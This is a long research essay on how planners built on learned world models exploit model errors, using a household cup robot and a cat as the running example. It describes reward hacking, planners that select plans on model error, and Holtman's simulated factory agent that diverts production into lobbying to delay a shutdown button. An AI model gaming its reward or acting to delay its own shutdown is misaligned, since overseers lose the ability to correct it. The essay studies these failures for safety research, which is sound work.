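If a world model adds 1 mm of error to a robot's predicted position at each step, and existing error grows by 10% per step, the prediction is off by 16 mm after ten steps and almost 1.2 meters after 50, which is five seconds of driving at ten steps a second. Without the 10% growth, the error after 50 steps would be 5 cm. Some errors shrink, since a ball that rolls into a corner ends up there whether or not the model had its speed right. Shorter rollouts limit the growth but leave out any harm that comes later. For example, a planner that looks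 ten seconds ahead will never predict that a cat reaches the road several minutes after the robot opens the front door.

**Leaving out what does not affect reward.** Some world models learn only what they need for predicting reward and choosing actions. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model, works this way and never reconstructs what it observes. During training, developers penalize such a model for wrong predictions of reward. If the cat does not affect deliveries, the model can leave it out of its internal state without penalty and use the limited space for cups and furniture. Training the model to reconstruct the whole camera image is only a partial remedy, because it can then use up its capacity on predictable but irrelevant detail, such as the pattern of the curtains. Training it to predict the safety cost as well penalizes it somewhat for leaving out the cat, if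 the recordings include costs that involve cats. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, irrelevant visual detail reduced task reward. They rightly warn that a feature's irrelevance to reward is not evidence that it is safe to ignore.

**Goals defined over the model's own categories.** The planner scores predicted states because it can't observe future ones. "Contact with an animal" therefore means contact with whatever the model represents as an animal. If a cat is asleep under a blanket and the model represents it as a cushion, the model may correctly predict that the robot will push the lump five centimeters to the left, but the planner will assign no safety penalty. Reward has the same problem. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent that runs a car factory and receives reward for each new car counted by a sensing system, and notes that the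 system could count a non-car object that closely resembles a car. A planner can go wrong even more easily, because the false success only has to occur in a rollout. If the model predicts that the gripper holds a cup it has actually missed (a hallucinated grasp), the plan still gets the predicted reward.

**The model can wrongly predict what people want or will do.** A purely physical model computes the next state from the present physical state and the physical actions. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves out how people's observations lead to their actions, and that a robot among people also needs to represent their beliefs, intentions and emotions. For example, if a user has put a cup in the drawer by mistake, the robot can't help properly unless it recognizes the user's false belief. Missing a false belief can also be dangerous.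 Somebody who believes that the robot is still in the kitchen may step backward into its path, and a model that tracks only positions and speeds has no basis for predicting this. The Cruise robotaxi sped up because of a prediction about where a pedestrian would go. Wrong predictions about what people want are less noticeable, as when the robot clears away a full cup that its owner had only just put down. The paper reviews more than 100 studies and reports that most existing tests of the ability to model mental states use static text, so there is little evidence about how well robots do this in a room where people and objects move.

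### Why comparing more plans can make the error worse

A planner chooses the plan that looks best according to its model, so the model's errors don't affect its choices at random. A plan can look best because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose the planner compares 100 routes that are in truth equally good, each with value $V$. The model's estimate of route $i$ is $\hat V_i = V + \sigma e_i$, where the $e_i$ are independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the highest estimate. Since the true values are equal, this is simply the route with the largest error, and on average

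$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_i \hat V_i\Big] - V = \sigma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_i e_i\Big] \approx 2.5\,\sigma .$$

None of the 100 estimates is biased, but the estimate for the chosen route is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The average error is 0.85 standard deviations with three routes, 1.54 with ten, and about 3.24 with a thousand. Searching more routes therefore inflates the estimate more, although the inflation grows slowly.

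Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions. As a commenter on the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes, it resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions for contracts, where the lowest bidder is often the one who most underestimated the cost. According to the post, the curse lies in the inflated estimate and doesn't mean that the decision was bad. If 100 routes are equally good, the robot loses nothing by picking the overrated one.

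The planner does lose when the routes differ in value and the model is less reliable about some of them. Suppose 90 routes cross open floor, where data are plentiful, and ten run past the cat's basket, where data are scarce. Each open route is truly worth 1 point, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each route past the basket is truly worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.25 among the open routes and about 1.54 among those past the basket. The planner will therefore choose a route past the basket about two times in three, although all of them are worse than any open route.

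A safety limit has the same problem. Suppose there are 20 fast but dangerous routes, each with a 5% chance that the model wrongly rates it as safe. The chance that at least one gets past the limit is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, and the agent will then choose it because it is faster than the safe routes.

These numbers are based on independent errors. If the model overrates every route by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the error is harmless. Neighboring routes also share most of their error, so an error is less likely to make a bad route look good among 100 similar routes than among 100 unrelated ones. But model bias doesn't average out over repeated planning, so if the model is wrong about the basket today, the planner will probably find the same bad route again tomorrow.

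Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how much this matters for three published world models in simulated tasks. In one task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The usual planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance from the goal, and draws new sequences similar to those, repeating this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round and also extended the search to 60 rounds. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept falling.

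The search went wrong because, by the later rounds, the planner was selecting mostly on model error. After ten rounds, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but after 20 rounds only 44% did. On Wall, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Limiting the agent to actions within the range of the training data reduced this to 37%. The predicted cost was almost useless for detecting failure, separating failing plans from successful ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

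Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six at most 8%. Model exploitation is therefore common in these systems but far from universal. In these simulations, a failed plan meant only that the agent ended up in the wrong place. Frequent replanning also repairs much of the damage. On the Wall task, success reached 88% when searches stopped after ten rounds and the agent could plan a second time. A second plan would help the cup robot if the first one ended at the wrong side of the table, but it could not undo an injury to the cat.

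Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, saw a similar pattern with a different planner that already penalized uncertain predictions. In some environments, a longer horizon or more rounds of optimization reduced performance. They suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason, especially when the planning horizon is longer than the one used in training, but they didn't test this explanation.

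Holtman had made this point about powerful agents in general. He wrote that such an agent will have an "emergent and unsafe incentive" to find and exploit the prediction noise in the weak parts of its world model, unless it discounts plans whose outcomes are uncertain. The agent can have this incentive without any wish to deceive itself. Maximizing a predicted score is enough, because errors in the weak parts of the model can produce the highest predicted scores.

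### Good predictions and bad control

Engineers noticed some years ago that a model can improve as a predictor without improving as a guide to action. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its name. Developers train the model to make the observed next states as probable as possible,

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i),$$

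and then use it to maximize reward. Nothing in the first objective refers to the second. It weights every recorded step alike, whether or not any decision depends on that step.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments with 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal. On data from expert runs, models with better predictions tended to earn more reward, but on data spread over the whole range of states, there was no clear relation. The researchers then took one good pole-balancing model and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the prediction score. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score rose slightly. This proves that a model very close to a good one can earn much less reward, and that the usual score can fail to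 detect the difference. Because this was a deliberate attack on a simple task, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often acceptable while an agent has a single task, because the model can specialize in the situations that the agent's policy produces. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes, as it does for a household robot when it leaves the factory.

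### Reversed rankings

In May 2026 researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford put the worry into a definition. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards that policy $\pi$ would collect if the world followed the transition model $\mathcal T$, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each next state. Let $\mathcal T$ be the real world and $\mathcal T'$ the learned model. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

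$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

In the living room, $\pi$ could be "go around the cat" and $\pi'$ "squeeze past it". In reality the first is worth 9 and the second 6, but according to the model they are worth 9 and 10. The model's error of 4 on the second policy matters because it reverses the order of the two policies. An error that preserved the order would not count, however large it was.

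The main theorem is that such reversals are unavoidable on large sets of policies. If a set contains some policy together with all small variations of it, any model will rank at least one pair of policies in the set in the opposite order to reality, unless it rates all policies as equally good or ranks every pair correctly.

The proof can treat a policy as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. At any policy, there is a direction of change that raises the true value fastest and a direction that raises the model's value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the probabilities raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. The region can avoid reversed pairs only if the two directions agree at every policy in it. But the value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in these probabilities, so agreement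 throughout even a small region means that the true value and the model's value give the same ranking of *all* policies, which is one of the cases already set aside.

The reversals affect sensible policies too. The theorem still holds if one considers only policies within a small distance of the best one, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. A separate result covers the set of all policies that may change over time.

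Still, the theorem is less alarming than its title. It proves that there is a pair of policies the model ranks in the wrong order, but not that a planner will find that pair, and the two policies in the proof may differ only slightly. A robot that prefers a route one millimeter longer than the best one also has a reversed ranking. The theorem does rule out certifying a model on the ground that it ranks all policies correctly, since practically no learned model does.

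#### The link to reward hacking

An agent engages in *reward hacking* when it scores well on the reward its designers wrote down while failing at what they wanted. Skalse and colleagues defined this in 2022 in the same form, with two reward functions that rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The connection becomes visible if one writes the value of a policy as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mathcal R(s,a)\, \mathcal F^{\pi}_{\mathcal T}(s,a),$$

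where $\mathcal R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal F^{\pi}_{\mathcal T}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to do $a$ in $s$. A wrong goal spoils the first factor and a wrong model the second. The dial argument works for either, so the theorem on reward hacking comes out as a special case.

A wrong reward in the real world can reproduce any reversal that a wrong model causes. Such a reward is positive for each visit that $\pi'$ makes more often than $\pi$ and negative for each visit that $\pi'$ makes less often, so the agent prefers $\pi'$. This reproduces one reversed pair and not the agent's whole behavior, but it explains why an observer who sees the robot squeeze past the cat can't tell whether the model or the reward is wrong.

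Not every error in the goal can be reproduced by an error in the model. Suppose that in every state the designers want action 1 but reward action 2. The goal is as wrong as it can be, but no error in predicting the next state could cause the same reversal, because the reward doesn't depend on that state.

The two problems also differ when there is only a short list of policies to choose from. For reward hacking, apart from a degenerate case, there is always some imperfect but informative reward that causes no reversals on such a list. For world models, there is no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample is harmless, however, because every conceivable model ranks its three policies in the same correct order, so no informative disagreement is possible. It is not yet known whether a simple condition would make a short list safe.

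### How far ahead a model can be used

Since tiny reversals don't matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a tolerant version. A pair is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if reality prefers $\pi$ by more than $\varepsilon$ while the model prefers $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$. No such pair exists if the agent's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

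$\gamma$ is the discount factor, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has an effective horizon of ten steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, which makes $\varepsilon = 1$ equal to the full reward for one step. The model's error is

$$\delta = \tfrac12 \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a) - \mathcal T'(s'\mid s,a)\big| ,$$

the largest amount by which the model misstates the probability of any set of next states, in the one state and for the one action where it does worst. It ranges from 0 for a perfect model to 1.

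For $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula reduces to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A smaller tolerance shortens the horizon considerably:

| Worst-case error $\delta$ | Safe horizon at $\varepsilon=1$ | Safe horizon at $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 1.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 10.5 steps |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 steps | 100.5 steps |

Reducing the error a hundredfold allows a horizon only ten times longer. At ten steps a second, 11 steps take about one second and 101 steps about ten. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of 333 steps, which would require a worst-case error of about one in 110,000 at $\varepsilon=1$. For quick estimates, the paper gives a looser rule that the horizon is safe if it is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

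The derivation takes a few lines. Write $h$ for the effective horizon. A known result, the simulation lemma in its sharpest form, says that the model misjudges the value of any policy by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality, but $\pi'$ is better than $\pi$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model, then the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Each error is at most $B$, so $B$ must exceed $\varepsilon$. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives $H$.

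The bound can't be improved in general, as an example with a household robot proves. The robot is either "working", which gives a reward of 1 per step, or "wrecked", which gives 0 and is permanent. One way of turning is safe, and the other wrecks the robot with probability $\delta$ each time, but the model has them the wrong way around. At $\delta = 0.01$ and $h = 11$, the safe turn is worth 11 and the risky one 10, while the model values the safe turn at 10 and the risky one at 11. An error of one percentage point in the probability of an irreversible event is therefore enough to use up the whole tolerance when $h = 11$.

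The same mathematics applies to total safety costs as well as total rewards, but the developer must then choose $\varepsilon$ carefully. Suppose the cost is 1 if the cat dies and 0 otherwise. The cat can die only once, so the total costs of two policies never differ by more than 1, and a guarantee at $\varepsilon = 1$ rules out nothing. A developer who wants to rule out reversals of more than one percentage point in the risk of death needs the right-hand column of the table.

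The theorem is hard to use as a certificate. It assumes finitely many states and actions, while positions and speeds in a home are continuous. Developers can't measure $\delta$ without knowing the true probabilities in the worst state, which they may well never have recorded. $\delta$ also ignores how far off a prediction is. If the model predicts with certainty that a cup will land in one cell of a fine grid and it always lands in the next, $\delta$ is 1, just as it would be if the model had predicted that the cup would land across the room. And the bound is often much larger than the largest reversal that actually occurs. In one of the paper's examples with three states and a horizon of ten steps, a model with an error of 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while the bound was 8.79. Another model had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35. A third had an error of 0.14 and no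 reversals.

So the formula is best used as a warning. A developer who plans over hundreds of steps with a model that is wrong one time in a hundred in some situations has no general guarantee, and has to find out where the errors are.

### Is this a lack of capability or a failure of alignment?

In AI safety, *capability* is how well a system can pursue a goal, and *alignment* is whether it pursues what people want. One view is that all the failures described above come from a lack of capability. On this view, the robot hurts the cat because its predictions are poor, and it will stop once they are accurate.

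Two results support this. As $\delta$ goes to 0, the safe horizon grows without limit. Tian and colleagues also traced the failures on Wall to a simple mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions, so the model predicted that an action would move the agent half as far as it did. After they corrected the positions and trained the model further, without changing the goal, the share of solved problems that the final plan lost fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose from 39% to 82%. The same extra training on the uncorrected positions left success at about 42%.

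On the other view this is an alignment problem, because an accurate model can still rank options wrongly or serve a wrong goal. The Wall case also supports the point about ranking. The faulty model had a normal prediction score on held-out data, so a team that trusted the score would not have looked for the mistake. In a task called TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues recomputed some of a model's internal averages, which cut its prediction error from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose from 7% to 10%. That increase is only a few problems and could be noise, but the lower prediction error clearly didn't help.

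Holtman simulated what the agent in the car factory would do with a perfect model. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button that ends petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after six steps. The agent predicts all of this without error, and whenever it has any power to lobby, it diverts some production into lobbying to delay the button. Because Holtman deliberately gave it a perfect model, better prediction could not have changed the result. The accuracy made things worse, since an agent that couldn't foresee the button would have had no reason to lobby against it. The same problem applies to the proposal to give robots better models of people's beliefs and wishes. Such a model would help the cup robot stay out of its owner's way, but it would help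 the robot just as much to talk the owner out of switching it off.

In most cases, developers can tell what to fix by asking whether a perfect model would have prevented the harm. If it would have saved the cat, they need better predictions, particularly for the situations and actions that the planner selects, because average error over the training data mostly reflects other situations and actions. If the cat would have been hurt anyway, they need a different goal or safety cost. I would class exploitation of model error mainly as a capability problem, though the usual measures of capability don't detect it.

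Suppose the recordings did include cats, but the model dropped them because they made no difference to the reward. The robot then hits the cat because of both the model and the reward. A perfect model would have prevented the accident, but this model's prediction was wrong because of what the developers chose to reward. Training a larger network on more data with the same reward might improve every prediction about cups and still leave the cat out.

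## Gathering experience and human judgments before the agent acts

Before the cup robot enters a home, its developers need recordings from which the model can learn what happens when a wheel nears a cat's tail. They also need people's judgments about which outcomes are bad. An agent that learns by trial and error gets both from its own accidents, so it learns not to run over the tail only after doing so. The developers can avoid this only if the experience comes from another source, and what the agent can learn then depends heavily on which situations that source contains.

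### Where the data need to be good

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, present a driving system and give a short proof of which model errors cost an agent anything. Let $J(a)$ be the model's score for plan $a$, $J^\star(a)$ the true score, and $e(a)=J(a)-J^\star(a)$ the model's error. If the planner picks $\hat a$ and the best plan is $a^\star$, the loss is

$$J^\star(a^\star)-J^\star(\hat a)=\big[J(a^\star)-J(\hat a)\big]+e(\hat a)-e(a^\star)\le e(\hat a)-e(a^\star).$$

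The bracket can't be positive, because the planner chose the plan with the highest score, so the loss is limited by the errors on only two plans, $a^\star$ and $\hat a$. Recordings of careful operators reduce the error on $a^\star$, because what they do is similar to $a^\star$. The recordings do little to reduce the error on $\hat a$ if it is something no careful operator would try, such as cutting past the cat at full speed.

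Logs of ordinary work are cheap to collect and come from real homes, but they contain few accidents. Data that Qu and colleagues generated in a driving simulator give an idea of how much the number of accidents depends on who is driving. Their expert driver, a trained program, had 1,669 collisions in 10 million steps, while thirteen weaker drivers with noise added to their controls had 28,629 in total over about the same number of steps.

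Demonstrations made on request can cover more, because developers can ask for unusual behavior. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, told contractors to explore a virtual arena instead of just doing the task in it. They also varied the size of each movement at random, since a keyboard offers only a few fixed actions. The work was dull, and some contractors let the agent stand idle or drove it in a straight line. Good demonstrators also avoid danger, so their recordings are useful starting points for later exploration but don't show what happens after a mistake.

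A hand-built simulator can simulate any number of injuries to cats without harming a real one. But its engineers have to know how cats behave, and they can compute the force of a wheel on a tail far more reliably than they can predict whether the cat will jump up in time. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may at least come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator is limited by its data and how well it generalizes from them.

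Developers can also record staged failures, using dummies, soft barriers or a safety driver. These recordings include the consequences of mistakes, but only of mistakes that somebody thought of or that a weak policy happened to make.

### Why a record of successes predicts success

Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 grasps of a cup, and the cup stays in the gripper every time. A model trained to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible will predict that grasps succeed. It can't learn from these recordings that a bad gripper angle can cause a drop, because they contain no drops. When the planner later proposes a fast grasp at an odd angle, the model extrapolates from the successes and predicts that the cup will stay in the gripper.

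Operators also choose when to act, which biases the data even if it includes accidents. Say the cat is calm half the time and restless the other half. The operator can tell from its tail, but the robot's cameras are too coarse to show the difference. A close pass touches a calm cat 2% of the time and a restless one 40% of the time. If the operator passes only calm cats, the model will estimate the risk of a close pass at 2%. A robot that passes whenever it saves time will touch the cat on 21% of its passes. More recordings from the same operator will only narrow the model's estimate around 2%.

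The data can also bias the model in the opposite direction. Drivers brake hardest when they are in danger, so a model may learn that braking leads to collisions. To counter this, Qu and colleagues penalize their model in training whenever it predicts that adding braking to a maneuver makes it riskier. The penalty adds human knowledge by hand, and that knowledge doesn't hold everywhere. In a second simulator, where the other cars replay recorded journeys and can't react, slowing down can cause a rear-end collision, so the researchers dropped the penalty while the system learned from its own driving there.

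### Asking about accidents that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method for an agent that knows neither how its environment works nor which states are unsafe. A person knows which states are unsafe but has limited time.

The developers first train a simulator on existing recordings. An optimizer then searches the simulator for action sequences worth asking people about. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe four kinds. The first makes several reward models disagree as much as possible, so the answer is very informative. The second gets the highest predicted reward, which exposes behavior that the reward model wrongly rates highly. The third gets the lowest predicted reward, so it tends to contain accidents.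 The fourth is unlike anything seen before.

The person watches these imaginary episodes and gives each step a reward. A network learns to predict the rewards, the optimizer looks for new episodes, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. A planner that uses the learned simulator and reward starts controlling the real agent only after this.

The 2019 experiments used simulated people. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and started the test in the opposite corner, near a trap. Agents that learned from their own training runs didn't learn about the trap, and they crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test runs. ReQueST's agent didn't crash, but it reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of runs. In a car-racing game it scored up to about 1,700 points, while the alternatives scored below 1,000. But Rahtz and colleagues point out that the simulators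 had learned from random driving, which could itself have been dangerous in a real environment.

#### Real people and a cliff

Rahtz and colleagues replaced the random driving and the simulated people with contractors. Their agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without walls, where it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours recording about 15,000 journeys for the simulator. One contractor then watched short clips generated by the simulator and drew a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was. The contractor spent eight hours on 500 clips of random behavior and two hours on 200 clips with especially high or low predicted reward.

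Even in the best case, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training, and all of them were mistakes by the contractors who recorded the journeys. ReQueST's agent was less capable, eating two apples on average while the ordinary agent ate all three.

In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined an ordinary agent's reward. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent did the task, because its reward came from the contractor's curves.

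The researchers also removed every recording with a fall or a touched block, retrained the simulator and collected new curves. The agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had been told to mark being *near* the edge as bad, so the agent could stay away from the edge without ever predicting a fall.

Some dangers have no such edge, because a safe state can turn into a harmful one almost instantly. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. They suggest practicing with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator generalizes. The method should work for most approaches to the cat, because people can label "wheel 20 centimeters from the tail" as bad, but it won't help much when the tail flicks under a wheel from behind a curtain.

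### When the learned simulator is wrong

A person can judge only what the clip shows. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that the cat always jumps aside. The clip then ends with a cup on the table and an unharmed cat, and the owner approves it. The label is correct for the clip, but the same behavior could hurt a real cat. Collecting more labels from this simulator's clips would repeat the mistake. After release, the planner uses the same simulator, so its plans rely on the same wrong prediction.

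The simulator can also generate details that have no basis in the images it is given. In the arena with the blocks, it placed blocks in arbitrary positions if none were visible in the first image. Rahtz and colleagues solved this by starting the agent only where it was likely to see them. The cup robot's developers can't rely on this solution, because they can't ensure that the cat is in view at the start of every delivery.

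Searching for informative clips adds to the problem, because an optimizer that looks for extreme rewards also finds the simulator's extreme errors. ReQueST can restrict the search to more realistic behavior, but this makes the clips less informative. According to Leike and Reddy, the best compromise differs between tasks, so developers have to find it again for each robot.

Rahtz and colleagues write that their simulators did not stay coherent over a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough to show that the agent was safe. Their experiment is still good evidence that labels from an imperfect simulator can prevent many accidents. The simulator's prediction error fell smoothly with more data, but more journeys through an arena without cats would give it no examples of cats.

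### A person at the wheel, and a reason for each preference

In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues have a person find the interesting situations by driving inside the learned simulator and crashing there on purpose. In the car-racing game, ten such drives took about five minutes, while ReQueST's optimizer needed 145 minutes to produce 45 clips. The person's drives were also more varied, and the agent scored higher with the same number and kind of labels.

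Their full method, DROPJ, then shows the person two clips and asks whether each is safe. Only if both are does it ask which one the person prefers. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$p = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_1-R_2=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Training pushes $p$ toward a label. If both clips are safe and the person prefers the first, the label is 0.75, which a reward gap of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ fits exactly. If the second clip is unsafe, the label is 1. No finite gap gives $p = 1$, so the gap keeps widening as training continues. A safety objection therefore affects the reward much more than a preference for speed, whose effect is limited.

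This distinction cut the car's time on the grass from 6.3% to almost zero, but lowered its score from 2,423 points to 2,097. The extra safety questions added less than a second to each comparison, and 500 comparisons took about an hour, which is a reasonable amount of time to ask of a household.

When both clips in a pair are unsafe, the pair gets a label of 0.5, so the basic version learns nothing about which accident is worse. An extended version ranks types of accident by severity, but changing the weight of one type can affect how often others happen. When Kazantzidis and colleagues gave collisions with other cars slightly less weight, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

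They also disagree that safe recordings are enough. Their simulator learned from 600 games that included some deliberate mistakes, and they recommend that developers of real vehicles use past failures or controlled ones, such as a gentle stop against a foam barrier. The cup robot's developers could ask the same questions but store the answers about safety separately, as training data for the safety cost. DROPJ merges those answers into the reward, so enough deliveries could still outweigh an injury.

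### Choosing where to practice

A simulator of homes might let developers vary the lighting, rugs, clutter and number of pets. If the agent practices equally in all combinations, it spends most of its time in rooms that the model already predicts well. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) presents WAKER, which most often samples the environments where the model makes the largest errors predicting its own next internal state. WAKER needs no task or reward, so developers can use it before they decide what the agent will do.

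The aim is to limit regret in the worst environment. For environment $\theta$ and policy $\pi$, that means making

$$\max_\theta\big(V^*_\theta-V^\pi_\theta\big)$$

as small as possible, where $V^*_\theta$ is again the best achievable value. The paper connects this maximum with the model's largest error across environments. The reasoning resembles the inequality about two plans. If the model is nearly right about every plan in every environment, a policy chosen with it can't do much worse than the best one anywhere.

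Suppose the model misplaces objects by 2 cm in an empty room, 3 cm in a cluttered one and 30 cm in a room with a cat. The average error of about 12 cm doesn't show how inaccurate the model is in the room with the cat, but WAKER would send the agent there most often. In several simulated control tasks that used camera images, policies trained in the resulting models performed much better in unfamiliar environments than policies from other methods that also used no expert knowledge.

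WAKER can only choose among environments that somebody has built, so it won't detect that the simulator is missing something the robot will meet, such as a cat. A large error may also be due to chance, and an error measure that doesn't separate chance from what the model has yet to learn would keep selecting the environment with the most erratic cat long after the model had learned all it could. The approach should be used only in a simulator, because in a real home it would lead the robot straight to the cat, as a bonus for poor predictions would.

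### Learning from other drivers' accidents

SAFER, the driving system of Qu and colleagues, collects examples of failure from drivers worse than the one it is meant to become. The thirteen weaker drivers are copies of a learning program saved at different stages of its training. Scripts also make an expert driver brake when it should go, or keep accelerating when it should brake. The acceleration script runs only if the expert could still stop in time afterward. Each episode continues until a collision or another violation. At every step, the expert records what it would have done and how good the situation is. The first dataset has 22 million steps and 30,566 collisions.

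SAFER learns a world model and a separate estimate of collision risk from these data. Ten times a second, its planner compares plans for the next 1.6 seconds, subtracting a penalty for predicted collisions from each plan's score. The table shows the system's results on 76 routes in the simulator CARLA, each driven three times. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation.

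| System | Driving score | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Vehicles hit per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert's recorded choices | 0.65 | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| Plans with the world model | 0.62 | 20.6 | 31.7 |
| Adds the collision penalty | 0.70 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| Adds learning from its own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Adds data on crossing pedestrians | 0.80 | 5.5 | 16.0 |

Planning with a model trained on thousands of collisions was no safer than imitation, but pedestrian collisions fell once the planner also used the learned collision risk. The last row is the best support for staging failures. The researchers found that pedestrian collisions were rare in their data, so they added 6.5 million steps, many with pedestrians stepping into the road, and retrained the system. It then hit fewer pedestrians but got stuck more often.

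None of these systems learned from the expert's driving alone, so the comparison can't show how much the failures contributed overall. The value of the expert's judgments is also uncertain, because DreamerV3, trained on the same data without them, scored 0.82 and hit only 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km. In the second simulator, when another car deliberately cut across their path, DreamerV3 crashed in 44% of scenarios and SAFER in 31%, but SAFER had also practiced in that simulator beforehand.

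On recorded collisions from its own training data, the model estimated a collision probability above 50% in at least 95% of cases from one second before impact, with no false alarms. But when SAFER itself crashed, the estimate exceeded 50% in only about 5% of cases. This is to be expected, because the planner avoids every plan with a high predicted risk, so the collisions that remain are mostly those the model failed to predict. Staged accidents reduce the number of these blind spots, but the planner will still run into the ones that are left.

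All of this happened in simulation, with a complete bird's-eye view of the traffic. The researchers suggest a proving ground with a safety driver as the next step. A furnished test room would serve the same purpose for the cup robot.

### Does the agent group actions as people do?

Nobody can label every harmful action, so the agent has to generalize from a few labeled examples. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is penalized for stealing candy and should conclude that worse thefts are wrong too. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar.

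In the simplest version of the mathematical model, the agent knows the score of one action and predicts the score of a new action by multiplying the known score by the similarity between the two actions. Suppose the cup robot bumps a dog and gets a score of −10. If it represents bumping a cat as 0.9 similar, it predicts −9 and avoids the cat. If the similarity is only 0.1, because it represents a sleeping cat as something like a cushion, it predicts −1 and may treat a slightly faster delivery as worth bumping the cat.

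Wynn and colleagues asked people to rate 50 briefly described actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to each other. A learning program then repeatedly chose an action from a menu and received its human morality rating as the reward. The program's measure of similarity between actions came from one of several language models and stayed fixed. Programs whose similarity measures were closer to people's ratings chose fewer actions rated below 50 while they learned, and did better on 25 actions they had never tried.

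Human-like similarities seem to cause the improvement, because the programs also got better when the researchers gradually shifted a model's similarities toward the human ones. In separate simulations, using a sufficiently distorted notion of similarity was worse than using none. The results mostly held for ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness, but for ratings of an action's difficulty, similarity did not significantly help with new actions.

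Chatbots that chose actions directly took almost no harmful ones, and their harmful choices correlated only weakly with human-like similarity (−0.16). Human-like similarity therefore matters most for agents that start without a chatbot's training, which may well include a model trained on videos of living rooms. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and choosing from a written menu is much simpler than steering a robot around a cat. But the cup robot's developers can use the same method with little effort, by asking people which scenes belong together and checking whether the model's internal states group them the same way.

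### A data plan for the cup robot

The developers can combine these sources so that each person judges only what that person is competent to judge.

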